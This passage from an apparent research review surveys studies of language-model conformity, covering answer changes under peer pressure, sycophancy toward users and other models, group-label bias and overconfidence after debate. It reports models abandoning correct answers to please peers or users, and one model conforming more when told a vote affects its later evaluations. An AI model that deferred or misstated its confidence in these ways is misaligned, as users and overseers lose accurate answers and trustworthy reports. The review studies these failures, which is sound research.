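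Averages can hide differences between individual answers, so Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested whether a model's own signals, including stated confidence and token probabilities, can identify harmful revisions. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so detecting harmful revisions means detecting which of the revised answers were originally right. Across six model families, the best signal identified right first answers with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89.

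These scores are better than chance, but too low to separate harmful revisions cleanly from beneficial ones. A confidence threshold that caught about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Combining stated confidence with two measures based on token probabilities did no better than the best single signal. This limit applies only to signals from the model itself, so an outside check, such as a search or a calculation, could still do better.

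### Whether first-round confidence predicts conformity

A model's confidence before it sees its peers' answers might still show which of its own answers are at risk of changing. Testing this requires separating conformity from changes the model would have made anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate runs. In one it saw only its own earlier answer, in another it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well.

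GPT-4o changed 37.0% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and 46.9% when it saw its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues count a change as *strict conformity* only if the model kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the group. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases in which the model had kept its answer alone. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

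The control has limits. On GPQA questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to "reconsider" but only 8.8% when asked to answer again, so the wording of the request causes some of the changes. An answer that stays the same in one run may also change by chance in the next, so some apparent conformity could be random.

Qu and colleagues did not test the models without peers, but their test with six unsure peers comes close. In that test, Qwen changed 7.4% of its answers and Mistral changed 44.3%. Much of Mistral's harmful revision may therefore be due to instability rather than conformity.

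Hao and colleagues recorded first-round confidence in two ways, as a stated percentage and as the token probability of the answer letter, which they call implicit confidence.

| First-round answers | Stated confidence | Implicit confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 99.5 | 91.7 |
| Wrong | 97.2 | 87.1 |
| Kept alone, then changed to a peer's answer | 96.7 | 85.8 |
| Kept in all three runs | 97.4 | 88.6 |

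The first two rows cover all questions, and the last two only the disputed ones. Stated confidence was near the maximum throughout, although only 75% of the answers were right. Copies that later conformed had stated only 0.7 points less confidence than those that kept their answers, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap in implicit confidence was 2.8 points, but because those scores varied more, this was still only about 0.15 standard deviations.

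Implicit confidence may also be high because GPT-4o writes out its reasoning before its answer. Once the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the model is very likely to give the matching letter, even if it was uncertain at the start.

For correct answers that GPT-4o had kept when alone, the number and distribution of peer answers predicted harmful conformity with an AUROC of 0.79. A set of other features, including confidence, predicted it no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48.

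Confidence better predicts which answers a model will abandon when every answer faces the same pressure. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus 14,055 cases in which both had first answered correctly. Each model then saw three peers backing the same wrong answer and one backing the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned 5.1% of its answers, and its confidence in those had been 1.33 standard deviations lower than in the ones it kept. For Qwen3-Plus, the gap was 1.83 standard deviations. The debate experiment probably obscured this relationship because it included only disputed questions and the amount of opposition varied.

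Earlier work on smaller models also found that models conform less when they are initially more confident. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, measured initial confidence on exam questions by token probability. This confidence was significantly higher on questions where a model never followed a unanimous wrong group than on those where it did so at least once. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found the same relationship with a single peer.

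Repeated sampling can also measure a model's confidence without relying on the model's own rating. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, each question 50 or 100 times, and then had a user suggest a different answer. Depending on the dataset, models switched to the user's answer 11 to 28 percentage points more often when their samples had disagreed than when all had matched. Even when every sample matched, they switched 10% to 29% of the time. These results may not hold when the pressure comes from other agents instead of a user.

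How confident the peers sound has no consistent effect. Zhu and colleagues found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters conformed more when peers used confident phrasing than when they used neutral phrasing. In the larger models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, four peers who said they were "absolutely certain" overturned 18.6% of correct MMLU answers, compared with 22.8% when peers stated their answers plainly.

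### Whether reasoning or reflection helps

Qu and colleagues tried two common remedies. In one, chain-of-thought prompting, they asked the model to reason step by step in both rounds. In the other, reflection, they added a third round in which the model reviewed the conversation and could change its answer again. The revision rates below include the prompts in which one peer had a title.

When the peers were unanimously wrong, chain-of-thought reduced the rate of harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5%. But when they were unanimously right, it also reduced the rate of beneficial revision, from 52.7% to 32.5%. Reflection reduced the harmful rate to 41.2% and the beneficial rate to 33.4%. Each method removed more than a third of both the harmful and the beneficial revisions.

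The researchers suggest that chain-of-thought makes the model stick to its earlier reasoning, which remains visible in the second round. When the first answer was wrong and all six peers were right, models kept their wrong answer in 50.3% of cases with chain-of-thought and 27.4% without it. Reflection mostly sent models back to their first answer. In the prompts where no peer had a title, it reversed harmful revisions more often than beneficial ones (47.9% compared with 29.8%).

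Hussain and Nielbo found a similar trade-off with a reflection prompt on MMLU. Models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers but corrected 15.3 points fewer of their wrong ones. On subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, step-by-step reasoning helped models keep 7.2 points more of their right answers and correct 9.6 points more of their wrong ones. It made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. The researchers drew this division after seeing the pattern across datasets, so it needs testing on new questions.

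Their result may differ from Qu and colleagues' because their models reasoned only once, after seeing the peers' answers, and had no earlier reasoning to defend. A model that reasons this way can check the peers' answers, provided it can solve the problem.

Hao and colleagues used first-round confidence and the pattern of peer answers to predict which copies of GPT-4o would adopt a peer's answer. They told the 20% most likely to switch to do so only if they could identify a concrete reason. Within that group, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial changes by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The researchers could predict which answers were likely to change, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

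## Whether it matters who the peers are

A model that adopts an answer given by six peers may be responding to the peers, or only to six lines of text that repeat the answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction that social psychologists use for people, between *informational influence*, which is accepting what others say as evidence, and *normative influence*, which is going along with others to gain approval or avoid conflict. Presenting a claim without a speaker should remove much of its effect if models treat other models as social partners, but should change little if they merely follow text.

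### Removing the speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (July 2026), two researchers tested how models respond to a claim when no speaker is attached to it. They reused the questions from the six-peer experiment and tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read six inserted lines, and answered again with its first answer still in view. In the speaker-free condition, the lines repeated a sentence such as "The answer is B." In other conditions, the same claim came from numbered persons, from named peers who sounded fairly sure, or from a panel of expert professors.

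The table shows how often models abandoned right answers when the lines backed a wrong one, and how often they corrected wrong answers when the lines backed the right one.

| What the model read before answering again | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six claims, no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
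| Six claims from numbered persons | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Six claims from named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Six claims from an expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |

The models still showed most of the apparent conformity when the lines had no speaker. Attributing the lines to numbered persons even reduced conformity on average, but the effect varied by model. The rate fell from 91.8% to 60.9% in Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

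The wording mattered little, since paraphrasing the six lines left the rate at 65.9%. When the lines named an option that didn't exist, the rate dropped to 15.2%. The speakers also didn't act as separate votes. In a test with two of the models, a single line without a speaker overturned 91.6% of right answers, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker and 62.7% for six. Group size had a similarly weak effect on the frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested, with ten participants often moving a model no more than five did.

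The prompt's description of the text did affect how often the models changed right answers. In a test with the same two models, the six claims overturned 98.9% of right answers when the prompt attributed them to a retrieved reference, and still overturned 52.0% when it described them as an unrelated random string.

But the 66.5% figure overstates how much the claim itself sways models. When the six speaker-free lines repeated the right answer to a model that had already given it, the model still switched to a wrong one in 25.7% of cases. That is 15 points more than after a simple request to double-check, so the inserted text seems to make models more likely to change their answers, whatever it claims. Models may also still attribute the lines to a speaker, since a chat model can take any text in its prompt as coming from the user. The researchers argue against this because the effect persisted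 when the claim appeared in a "corrupted log" (67.7%), but a user could have pasted in the log.

### Sycophancy toward other models

Sycophancy means agreeing with a speaker because the speaker holds the view, and the speaker can be another model. *When Identity Skews Debate* measures it in debates between five copies of one model, each of which sees one other copy's response. When the two disagree, *conformity* is the share of cases in which the agent moves to its peer's previous answer, and *obstinacy* is the share in which it keeps its own. The researchers represent the agent's belief as a weight α on each possible answer. Reading a response adds a further weight w to the answer it gives, and w may depend on who wrote it. This leads to:

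conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total weight

The α terms represent what the agent already believed about the two answers. The w terms represent identity bias, which is positive when the agent is sycophantic and negative when it favours its own answer.

For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, the gap was 0.608. An agent that always chose one of the two answers would produce this gap by following its peer 80% of the time. When the researchers removed the labels showing which response was the agent's own, the gap fell to 0.024. Without labels, the gap should be near zero, because neither of two answers from identical models has an advantage on average. The 0.608 gap therefore shows that labels alone made the model defer to a copy of itself. Gemma 3 12B instead favoured its own answer when it could see it next to a single adviser's, so the direction of the bias depends on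 the model and the setting.

Bito and colleagues tested more directly whether models conform to seek approval, which deference to a label doesn't show. They used a vote with no right answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference and told it that the peers it had asked preferred the other fruit. Four of six models conformed more when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 wasn't among the four, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. The peers' opinions were the same in every condition, so the differences didn't come from new information about the fruit.

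This is the clearest evidence for normative influence, but it may not extend to factual questions. It matters little which fruit a group displays, so a model playing its assigned role can sensibly vote with the colleagues who will evaluate it. On exam questions, as described earlier, a user's false claim moved frontier models by similar amounts whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

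### Group labels, allies and credentials

Labels can also change answers to factual questions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, using only questions that each model had answered correctly alone. Seven invented participants all gave the same wrong answer, without reasons. One sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and a label after each participant's name showed that participant's group. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

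| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The blue and green result is the most striking because the colours carry no information about who is right. Changing only the peers' colour more than quadrupled the odds of conforming. In the speaker-free experiment, an expert panel only doubled the odds compared with no speaker. A source label can therefore have a large effect when the claim alone has a modest one.

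The researchers then replaced one of the seven participants with an ally who gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people in the 1950s, an ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The models barely reacted to an ally from the majority's group. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other one, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the majority came from the other group and the ally from the model's own, it fell from 7.6% to 5.2%. A model that weighed the answers as evidence shouldn't conform more when an ally gives the correct answer. The ally's different label may have made the group boundary more noticeable.

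Credentials had a similar effect. Describing the majority as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, and describing it as not safety-aligned lowered conformity to 6.2%, although safety alignment is weak evidence of whether a peer can answer a science question. When the models reasoned before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers halved to 6.7%, and the average difference between own-group and other-group majorities shrank to 2.5 points.

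Soffer and colleagues argue that this pattern isn't sycophancy, because a model disposed to please others would have no reason to follow a green peer less often than an unlabelled one, and training on human preferences should favour human majorities over AI ones. But the results don't show that models identify with a group. The prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and the same words appeared beside the peers' answers, so the model could have matched the labels without any notion of membership. The experiment also had no speaker-free condition, so we can't tell how much of the 13.3% depended on having peers.

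### Expertise, plausibility and order

A named source can also matter because it is more likely to be right. *Herd Behavior* tested this mainly with GPT-4o-mini and a single peer. On science questions from GPQA, the model changed 72% of its answers when the prompt called the peer an expert in the relevant field and 46% when it called the peer an expert in another field. Formal education mattered less. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model changed 51% of its answers when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when the peer had a high school diploma.

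The paper's main finding is that the model switches more often when its confidence in its own answer is low and its "perceived confidence" in the peer is high. Perceived confidence is the probability the model gave to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. The term is misleading because the peer never expresses any confidence. The model changed 48% of its answers when the peer backed the model's second choice, compared with 29% when the peer backed the model's least likely option.

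This gap would predict switching even in a model that trusted every peer equally. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.60, A 0.30 and C 0.05, and any peer's support multiplies the odds of an answer by four. If the peer says A, the odds of A against B rise from 1:2 to 2:1, and the model switches. If the peer says C, the odds of C against B rise only from 1:12 to 1:3, and the model keeps B. The result shows that a claim's plausibility matters, but it doesn't show how the model views the speaker.

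The model also switched more often when the prompt listed peers who disagreed with it before those who agreed. Reordering the opinions doesn't change the evidence, so this favours the view that models respond to the text's form. The failure of direct instructions also favours this view. On exam questions, the model changed 55% of its answers whether the prompt said "Please be agreeable" or "Please be stubborn".

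### Trust built over earlier rounds

In a working multi-agent system, models can learn whom to trust from previous exchanges. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tests this in five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a benchmark called KAIROS. The model reads four earlier quiz rounds, then sees three to six peers' answers to a new question before answering it. "Trust" is the share of earlier rounds in which the peers agreed with the model, whether or not the peers were right.

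When peers backed the most plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it before and 54.0% if they always had. Trust in them also raised the share of wrong answers it corrected when the peers gave the right answer, from 67.1% to 72.5%.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, varied whether the peers had been right in earlier rounds. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, abandoned an average of 23.5% of their right answers when six peers with no history gave a wrong one. The rate rose to 31.3% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds. When the peers had always been wrong before but now gave the right answer, the models abandoned 47.2% of their right answers. Some of the switching in this last case is reasonable, because a source's record of always being wrong is a reason to doubt its next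 answer.

However, neither experiment can separate trust from pattern-following. The history also contains the model's own earlier answers, which matched the peers' answers when the peers were right and differed when the peers were wrong. A model could keep agreeing or disagreeing without forming any view of the peers. One test would be to replace the peers with strangers in the final round. The effect should disappear if the model trusts particular peers, but persist if it is following the pattern.

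Song and colleagues report that confidence stayed roughly constant across trust levels, and suggest that trust changes what a model does more than how certain it is. But they measure confidence by how spread out the model's predictions are for its first answer, which it gives before any peers appear. If the comparison uses that measure, trust couldn't have affected the confidence they report.

### Who can change an auditor's estimate

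Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested current frontier models in the role of senior associates at an audit firm. Each model estimated a figure such as the allowance for unpaid customer bills. In one case, the client had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million. A challenger then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low and asked it to reconsider, without giving new evidence. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO).

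The table shows how often the estimate changed in eight of the twelve model settings. Each number is based on 36 trials. The number before the slash is for "too high", which pushes towards the client's figure, and the number after it is for "too low".

| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
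| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0% / 36% | 0% / 22% | 0% / 25% | 0% / 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17% / 94% | 0% / 36% | 0% / 31% | 0% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% / 44% | 14% / 33% | 6% / 17% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75% / 100% | 6% / 0% | 14% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% / 100% | 56% / 81% | 64% / 81% | 42% / 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 100% / 100% | 44% / 94% | 94% / 100% | 8% / 100% |
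| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning on | 92% / 100% | 83% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 33% / 19% |

Most models resisted the CFO, the only challenger with a stake in the result. The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered their estimates when the CFO pushed them towards the client's figure. For the GPT-6 models, this is weak evidence that the CFO's stake mattered, because they rarely gave in to anyone who called the estimate too high. There is better evidence from trials where challengers called the estimate too low. In those, GPT-6 Sol moved 25% of the time for the outside reviewer and 6% for the CFO, and Opus moved 17% and 0% of the time. Sonnet yielded to the partner but hardly to the fellow associate or the reviewer, which suggests that rank influenced it more than neutrality did.

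Wang concludes that models distinguish challengers by their stake in the outcome, not by whether they belong to the firm. The outside reviewer moved estimates significantly more than the CFO in ten of the twelve settings, although only four differences survived a correction for multiple comparisons. But the reviewer, unlike the CFO, is an auditor, so professional expertise could also explain this result. A CFO who calls the estimate too low is arguing against the client's figure, which should make the claim more credible. Opus and Sonnet still ignored it, as if they were discounting the CFO's role regardless of the claim.

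Hinting at a reward didn't make the model more compliant. When the partner hinted at a promotion or the CFO hinted at a job, estimates moved less than after an irrelevant remark of similar length. Opus called the CFO's hint a threat to its independence in every trial. Both hints also praised the model's work, which may have made it more willing to stand by its estimate. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the model seeks approval.

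The experiment measured numerical estimates and a risk rating, not confidence, so it could not detect whether a model kept its estimate but became less sure of it. No condition presented the disagreement without attributing it to a speaker, so the effect of unattributed disagreement on these models is still unmeasured.

### What each reading predicts for stated confidence

The evidence on factual questions best fits a position between these two readings, in which models treat a claim as evidence and use its source to decide how much it counts, often on poor grounds such as a colour. If models only followed repeated claims, they wouldn't respond so differently to blue and green peers. They also abandon two thirds of their right answers in response to text with no speaker, which they wouldn't do if they mainly sought approval.

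Stated confidence could help separate these possibilities. In the opening example, the model's confidence in B falls from 80% to 63% after a named peer says A. If the model follows text, its confidence should still fall to about 63% when the same claim appears without the name. If it was deferring to a social partner, its confidence should stay near 80%, apart from any drop caused by being asked to answer again. In the middle position, the result depends on whose name is removed. The model should be more confident in B without an expert's name than with it, and less confident without the name of a peer from another group than with it.

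If the influence is normative, a model that goes along with its peers only in public should also report high confidence in B when asked privately, even though it answers A. Its confidence in A, its current answer, should then be low.

None of these studies tested such predictions, because none analysed stated confidence. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* reported token probabilities before and after exposure, and *Herd Behavior* used the token probabilities of first answers to predict switching. Song and colleagues used the spread of the model's predictions. Soffer and colleagues, Weng and colleagues and *When Identity Skews Debate* measured answers, not confidence. Bito and colleagues recorded votes and, in one model, internal activations.

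When models in the speaker-free study abandoned a right answer, they gave the new wrong one an average token probability of 0.92. This could reflect a real change of mind, but a model that was merely complying would also give a high probability to the option letter it was about to write. The researchers asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 with every answer, but left the ratings out of their analysis. Comparing the ratings with and without speakers would be a first step towards distinguishing the two explanations, although the ratings describe only the current answer.

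## Confidence after debate and after agreement

Most of the peers described so far gave answers without reasons. Agents in working systems usually explain their answers and reply to each other over several rounds. These exchanges can be debates, in which each model defends an assigned side, or discussions, in which all the models look for the right answer. Models tend to finish both kinds of exchange more confident than they started, whereas stated confidence mostly fell when six simulated peers gave no reasons.

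### Debaters who bet on their own victory

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open models Gemma 3 27B and QwQ-32B. They adapted six motions from school debating championships, such as whether G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. In each round, both models wrote their speeches without seeing the other's speech for that round. After every speech, each model bet between 0 and 100 that it would win and explained its bet. Its opponent couldn't see the bet or the explanation.

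Before reading any opposing argument, the models put their chance of winning at 72.9% on average. This rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. The change in confidence varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B's confidence rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell slightly, from 65.4% to 64.0%.

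A model might bet high because it rates itself above its opponent. To rule out this explanation, the researchers had each model debate a copy of itself and told it so in the prompt. They then tried several variations.

| Version of the debate | Average opening bet | Average closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copy, bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% |
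| Identical copy, described as a highly skilled debater | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| Identical copy, 50% odds stated in the prompt | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Prompt to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% corrected their average opening bet, but the average still rose during the debate. About half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which opened at only 36% and 43%. On average, o3-mini and QwQ-32B opened and closed at 50%, so some models can keep to a stated probability throughout a debate.

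### Why two high bets cannot both be right

Exactly one side wins each debate, so calibrated bets on winning must average 50% across the 120 debaters in the 60 debates. The debaters' bets averaged 83.3%, which is 33 percentage points too high. This result doesn't depend on who won each debate, which matters because the researchers couldn't find a reliable judge. Their jury of six AI judges was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates, and it favoured the side opposing the motion in 72% of them.

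Two models in a debate can both reasonably bet 75% on winning, just as two card players can both be confident when each holds a strong hand. Each model places its closing bet after reading its own closing speech but not its opponent's, so the two bets rest on different information. Prasad and Nguyen call two simultaneous bets of 75% a logical impossibility, which is too strong for a single debate.

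But calibrated debaters could both bet 75% or more in at most a third of debates, little more than half the observed share. When both sides bet that high, one of them loses, so only half of those bets succeed. Calibration requires at least 75% of all such bets to succeed, so for every debate in which both sides bet that high, there must be at least two in which only the eventual winner did.

The rise in confidence during the debate is a further error. A debater that updates correctly can't predict that its confidence will rise on average, because that prediction would be a reason to raise it immediately. Individual bets should move as the arguments come in, but if the opening bets are calibrated, the average bet over many debates should stay constant. If the opening bets are too high, as they were here, the average should fall.

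### Whether a debater's bet is an estimate

One objection is that a debater told to win isn't estimating the truth. The prompts asked each model to explain why its side was winning, and the model placed its bet immediately afterwards, so the bet may just be more advocacy. The bet was also on a judge's verdict rather than on the motion itself, so a model could expect to win with a case it considered weak.

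The wording of the question is another reason for doubt. The researchers asked models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, but the size of a bet isn't the same as the estimated probability of winning. A gambler who cares only about the average return should bet everything at even odds, even with just a 51% chance of winning.

The last row of the table supports the objection. When the prompt asked the model to consider why its opponent could win, confidence rose by only 3 points. One-sided writing therefore seems to cause much of the rise in confidence. People who argue a case show a similar bias. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

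Other results suggest that the bets did reflect an estimate. They were about as high in private as when the opponent could see them, so bluffing doesn't explain them. In debates between different models, when the private explanation included a number, the bet conflicted with it in only 9% of cases. The models' opening bets also averaged 50% when the prompt gave those odds, as expected if they treated the bet as a probability.

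The debates therefore show that arguing for a side raises a model's stated chance of winning, even against an equally able opponent, but not that it raises confidence in a factual answer. Testing the effect on factual confidence requires questions with known answers and models that are allowed to change their responses.

### Discussions among cooperating agents

For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 7,300 runs in which groups of models worked on a shared task. The tasks covered finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, multi-step questions and programming. The groups usually had three, five or seven agents, drawn from open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In most non-programming tasks, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence as a percentage. It then read the others' answers,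 explanations and confidence and revised its own, for up to five rounds.

The researchers compared stated confidence between runs where the group ended with the right answer and runs where it ended with a wrong one. Each first-round figure below is the final average minus the average rise.

| Group's final answer | First-round confidence | Final confidence | Rise | Rise after an agent changed its answer |
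|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.6 | 93.1 | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| Wrong | 78.9 | 89.3 | 10.5 | 7.4 |

Confidence rose almost twice as much in runs that ended with a wrong answer as in runs that ended with a right one. Pitre and colleagues suggest that debate can strengthen commitment to an answer even when it is wrong. However, confidence in the wrong runs also started lower, so it had more room to rise. In both groups, it rose by roughly half the difference between its starting value and 100. The confidence gap between right and wrong runs also shrank from 8.7 points to 3.8, which is more damaging because it made confidence a weaker guide to which runs had succeeded.

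Agents that changed their answer also became more confident, whether the group ended right or wrong. Changing an answer is a sign that the agent can be mistaken, but the agent has also received evidence for the new answer. Higher confidence is reasonable if that evidence is good.

Unlike debaters, these agents can switch to a better answer, so some rise in their confidence in their current answer is expected. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in B on a two-option question, and a peer who is right 90% of the time answers independently. The peer agrees in 74% of cases, which should raise the model's confidence in B to 97%. In the other 26%, the model should switch to A with 69% confidence. Average confidence in B stays at 80%, but the model's average confidence in its current answer rises from 80% to 90%, as does its accuracy.

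The groups did become more accurate. On six of the datasets, the initial majority was right in 39% of runs and the final answer in 56%. A rise of 5 to 10 points in confidence is smaller than this gain. But final confidence was still too high, averaging about 90% while only 51% of all 7,300 runs ended correctly. This overconfidence and the narrow gap in confidence between right and wrong runs support the recommendation by Pitre and colleagues not to choose an agent or stop a discussion based on stated confidence alone.

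Their comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from the other agents, because a model may become more confident simply by answering again. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) controlled for this. Ten copies of a single model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B) either read each other's reasoning for two further rounds or revised their answers alone.

On hard exam questions, copies of Qwen agreed with the group's most common answer 90.1% of the time after debate and 81.7% after revising alone. But the group's answer was right only 60.7% of the time after debate, compared with 66.7% after revising alone. The agents were extremely overconfident in every condition, so overconfidence doesn't depend on having peers. However, debate made their confidence a less reliable guide to which answers were right.

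Debate sometimes reduced agreement. On hard arithmetic, agreement among copies of Ministral fell from 55.2% when they worked alone to 42.3% after debate, and their accuracy fell from 48.3% to 20.7%. The copies abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' answers.

### Two models reasoning about causes

Discussion can also improve accuracy while leaving confidence too high. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) paired two open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, such as whether a student who drank coffee would have scored lower without it. Each question included the causal relationships and probabilities needed to work out the answer.

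One of two models, chosen at random, answered first and stated its confidence. The other looked for flaws in the answer and gave its own. If the two agreed, the exchange ended. If not, the first model could defend its answer or change it, and the second then gave a final reply.

Confidence rose sharply after agreement. When a second model agreed immediately, it was usually very confident, even if the first had not been. Models that gave in to their opponent often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in their own. Those that defended their original answer didn't lower their confidence, even though a competent opponent had just disagreed.

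A jump in confidence after agreement could be justified. On their own, Qwen3 was right 84% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 78%. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 95% of the time. But the second model saw the first one's answer before giving its own, and the DeepSeek model is a Qwen2.5 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the true figure should be lower. The comparison is also between two different models, since the starting confidence is the first model's and the confidence after agreement is the second's.

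The defenders' confidence is harder to justify. If a model is 90% confident and an opponent with 78% accuracy independently reaches the other answer, the model's confidence should fall to 72%. A smaller drop may be reasonable if the model has read the opponent's argument and found a mistake in it. But sometimes the opponent's argument will be better than expected, so confidence should drop in at least some cases. On average, it didn't drop.

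The prompt may have contributed to these results. Vamosi and Forkert told the first model to be more self-confident, because in early trials the models had doubted their answers and taken much longer to respond. Neither model stated confidence below 60%, and both were about as confident in their wrong initial answers as in their right ones.

Even so, discussion corrected many mistakes. Qwen3's accuracy rose to 89% and DeepSeek-R1's to 87%. In 577 cases, discussion corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. A system that consulted a second model only when the first model's confidence was low would have missed these errors.

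### When agreement should raise confidence

Three agents who agree can justify much more confidence than one, but only if they reached their answers separately. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and neither answer is more likely in advance. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If they agree, the probability that they are right is:

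0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93

Log-odds give the same result. An agent with 70% accuracy contributes about 0.85, as given earlier, so three independent votes for the same answer add up to 2.54, or 93%. If two of the agents only repeat the third, their votes add no evidence, and the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

Most groups fall between these extremes. In a simple model, all the agents repeat a single opinion on some share of questions and answer independently on the rest. The table shows how often a unanimous answer is right when each agent is 70% accurate.

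| Questions on which all agents repeat one opinion | Three agents agree | Nine agents agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 87% | 78% |
| 20% | 84% | 74% |
| 40% | 78% | 72% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

Even a little copying removes most of the benefit of a large group. In the rows with some copying, nine agreeing agents justify less confidence than three. Nine independent agents would all be right only 4% of the time, so when nine agree, it is more likely that they repeated one opinion than that they each reached the same answer separately.

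Discussion creates this kind of dependence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three agents for twelve rounds. Of the groups that initially disagreed, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered without seeing each other's answers. Groups that started split two to one and later became unanimous adopted the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

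A two-to-one vote among independent agents with 70% accuracy justifies 70% confidence, because one of the two majority votes cancels the minority vote. If the third agent then joins the majority only because it is outnumbered, the evidence hasn't changed. But anyone who sees the unanimous final vote and assumes the agents voted independently will calculate 93% confidence. The extra 23 points come from counting the majority's opinion again. If the third agent instead checked the argument and found its own mistake, its change of answer does add evidence. Both cases end in the same unanimous vote, so no one can tell them apart from the final vote alone.

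Keeping the first-round answers would help, because the agents give them before they can influence each other. In the runs collected by Pitre and colleagues, groups that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, and those that needed further rounds were right 46% of the time. But harder questions take longer to settle, so this difference doesn't measure how much discussion weakens agreement as evidence that an answer is right.

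Even agents that never communicate may share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation:

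effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

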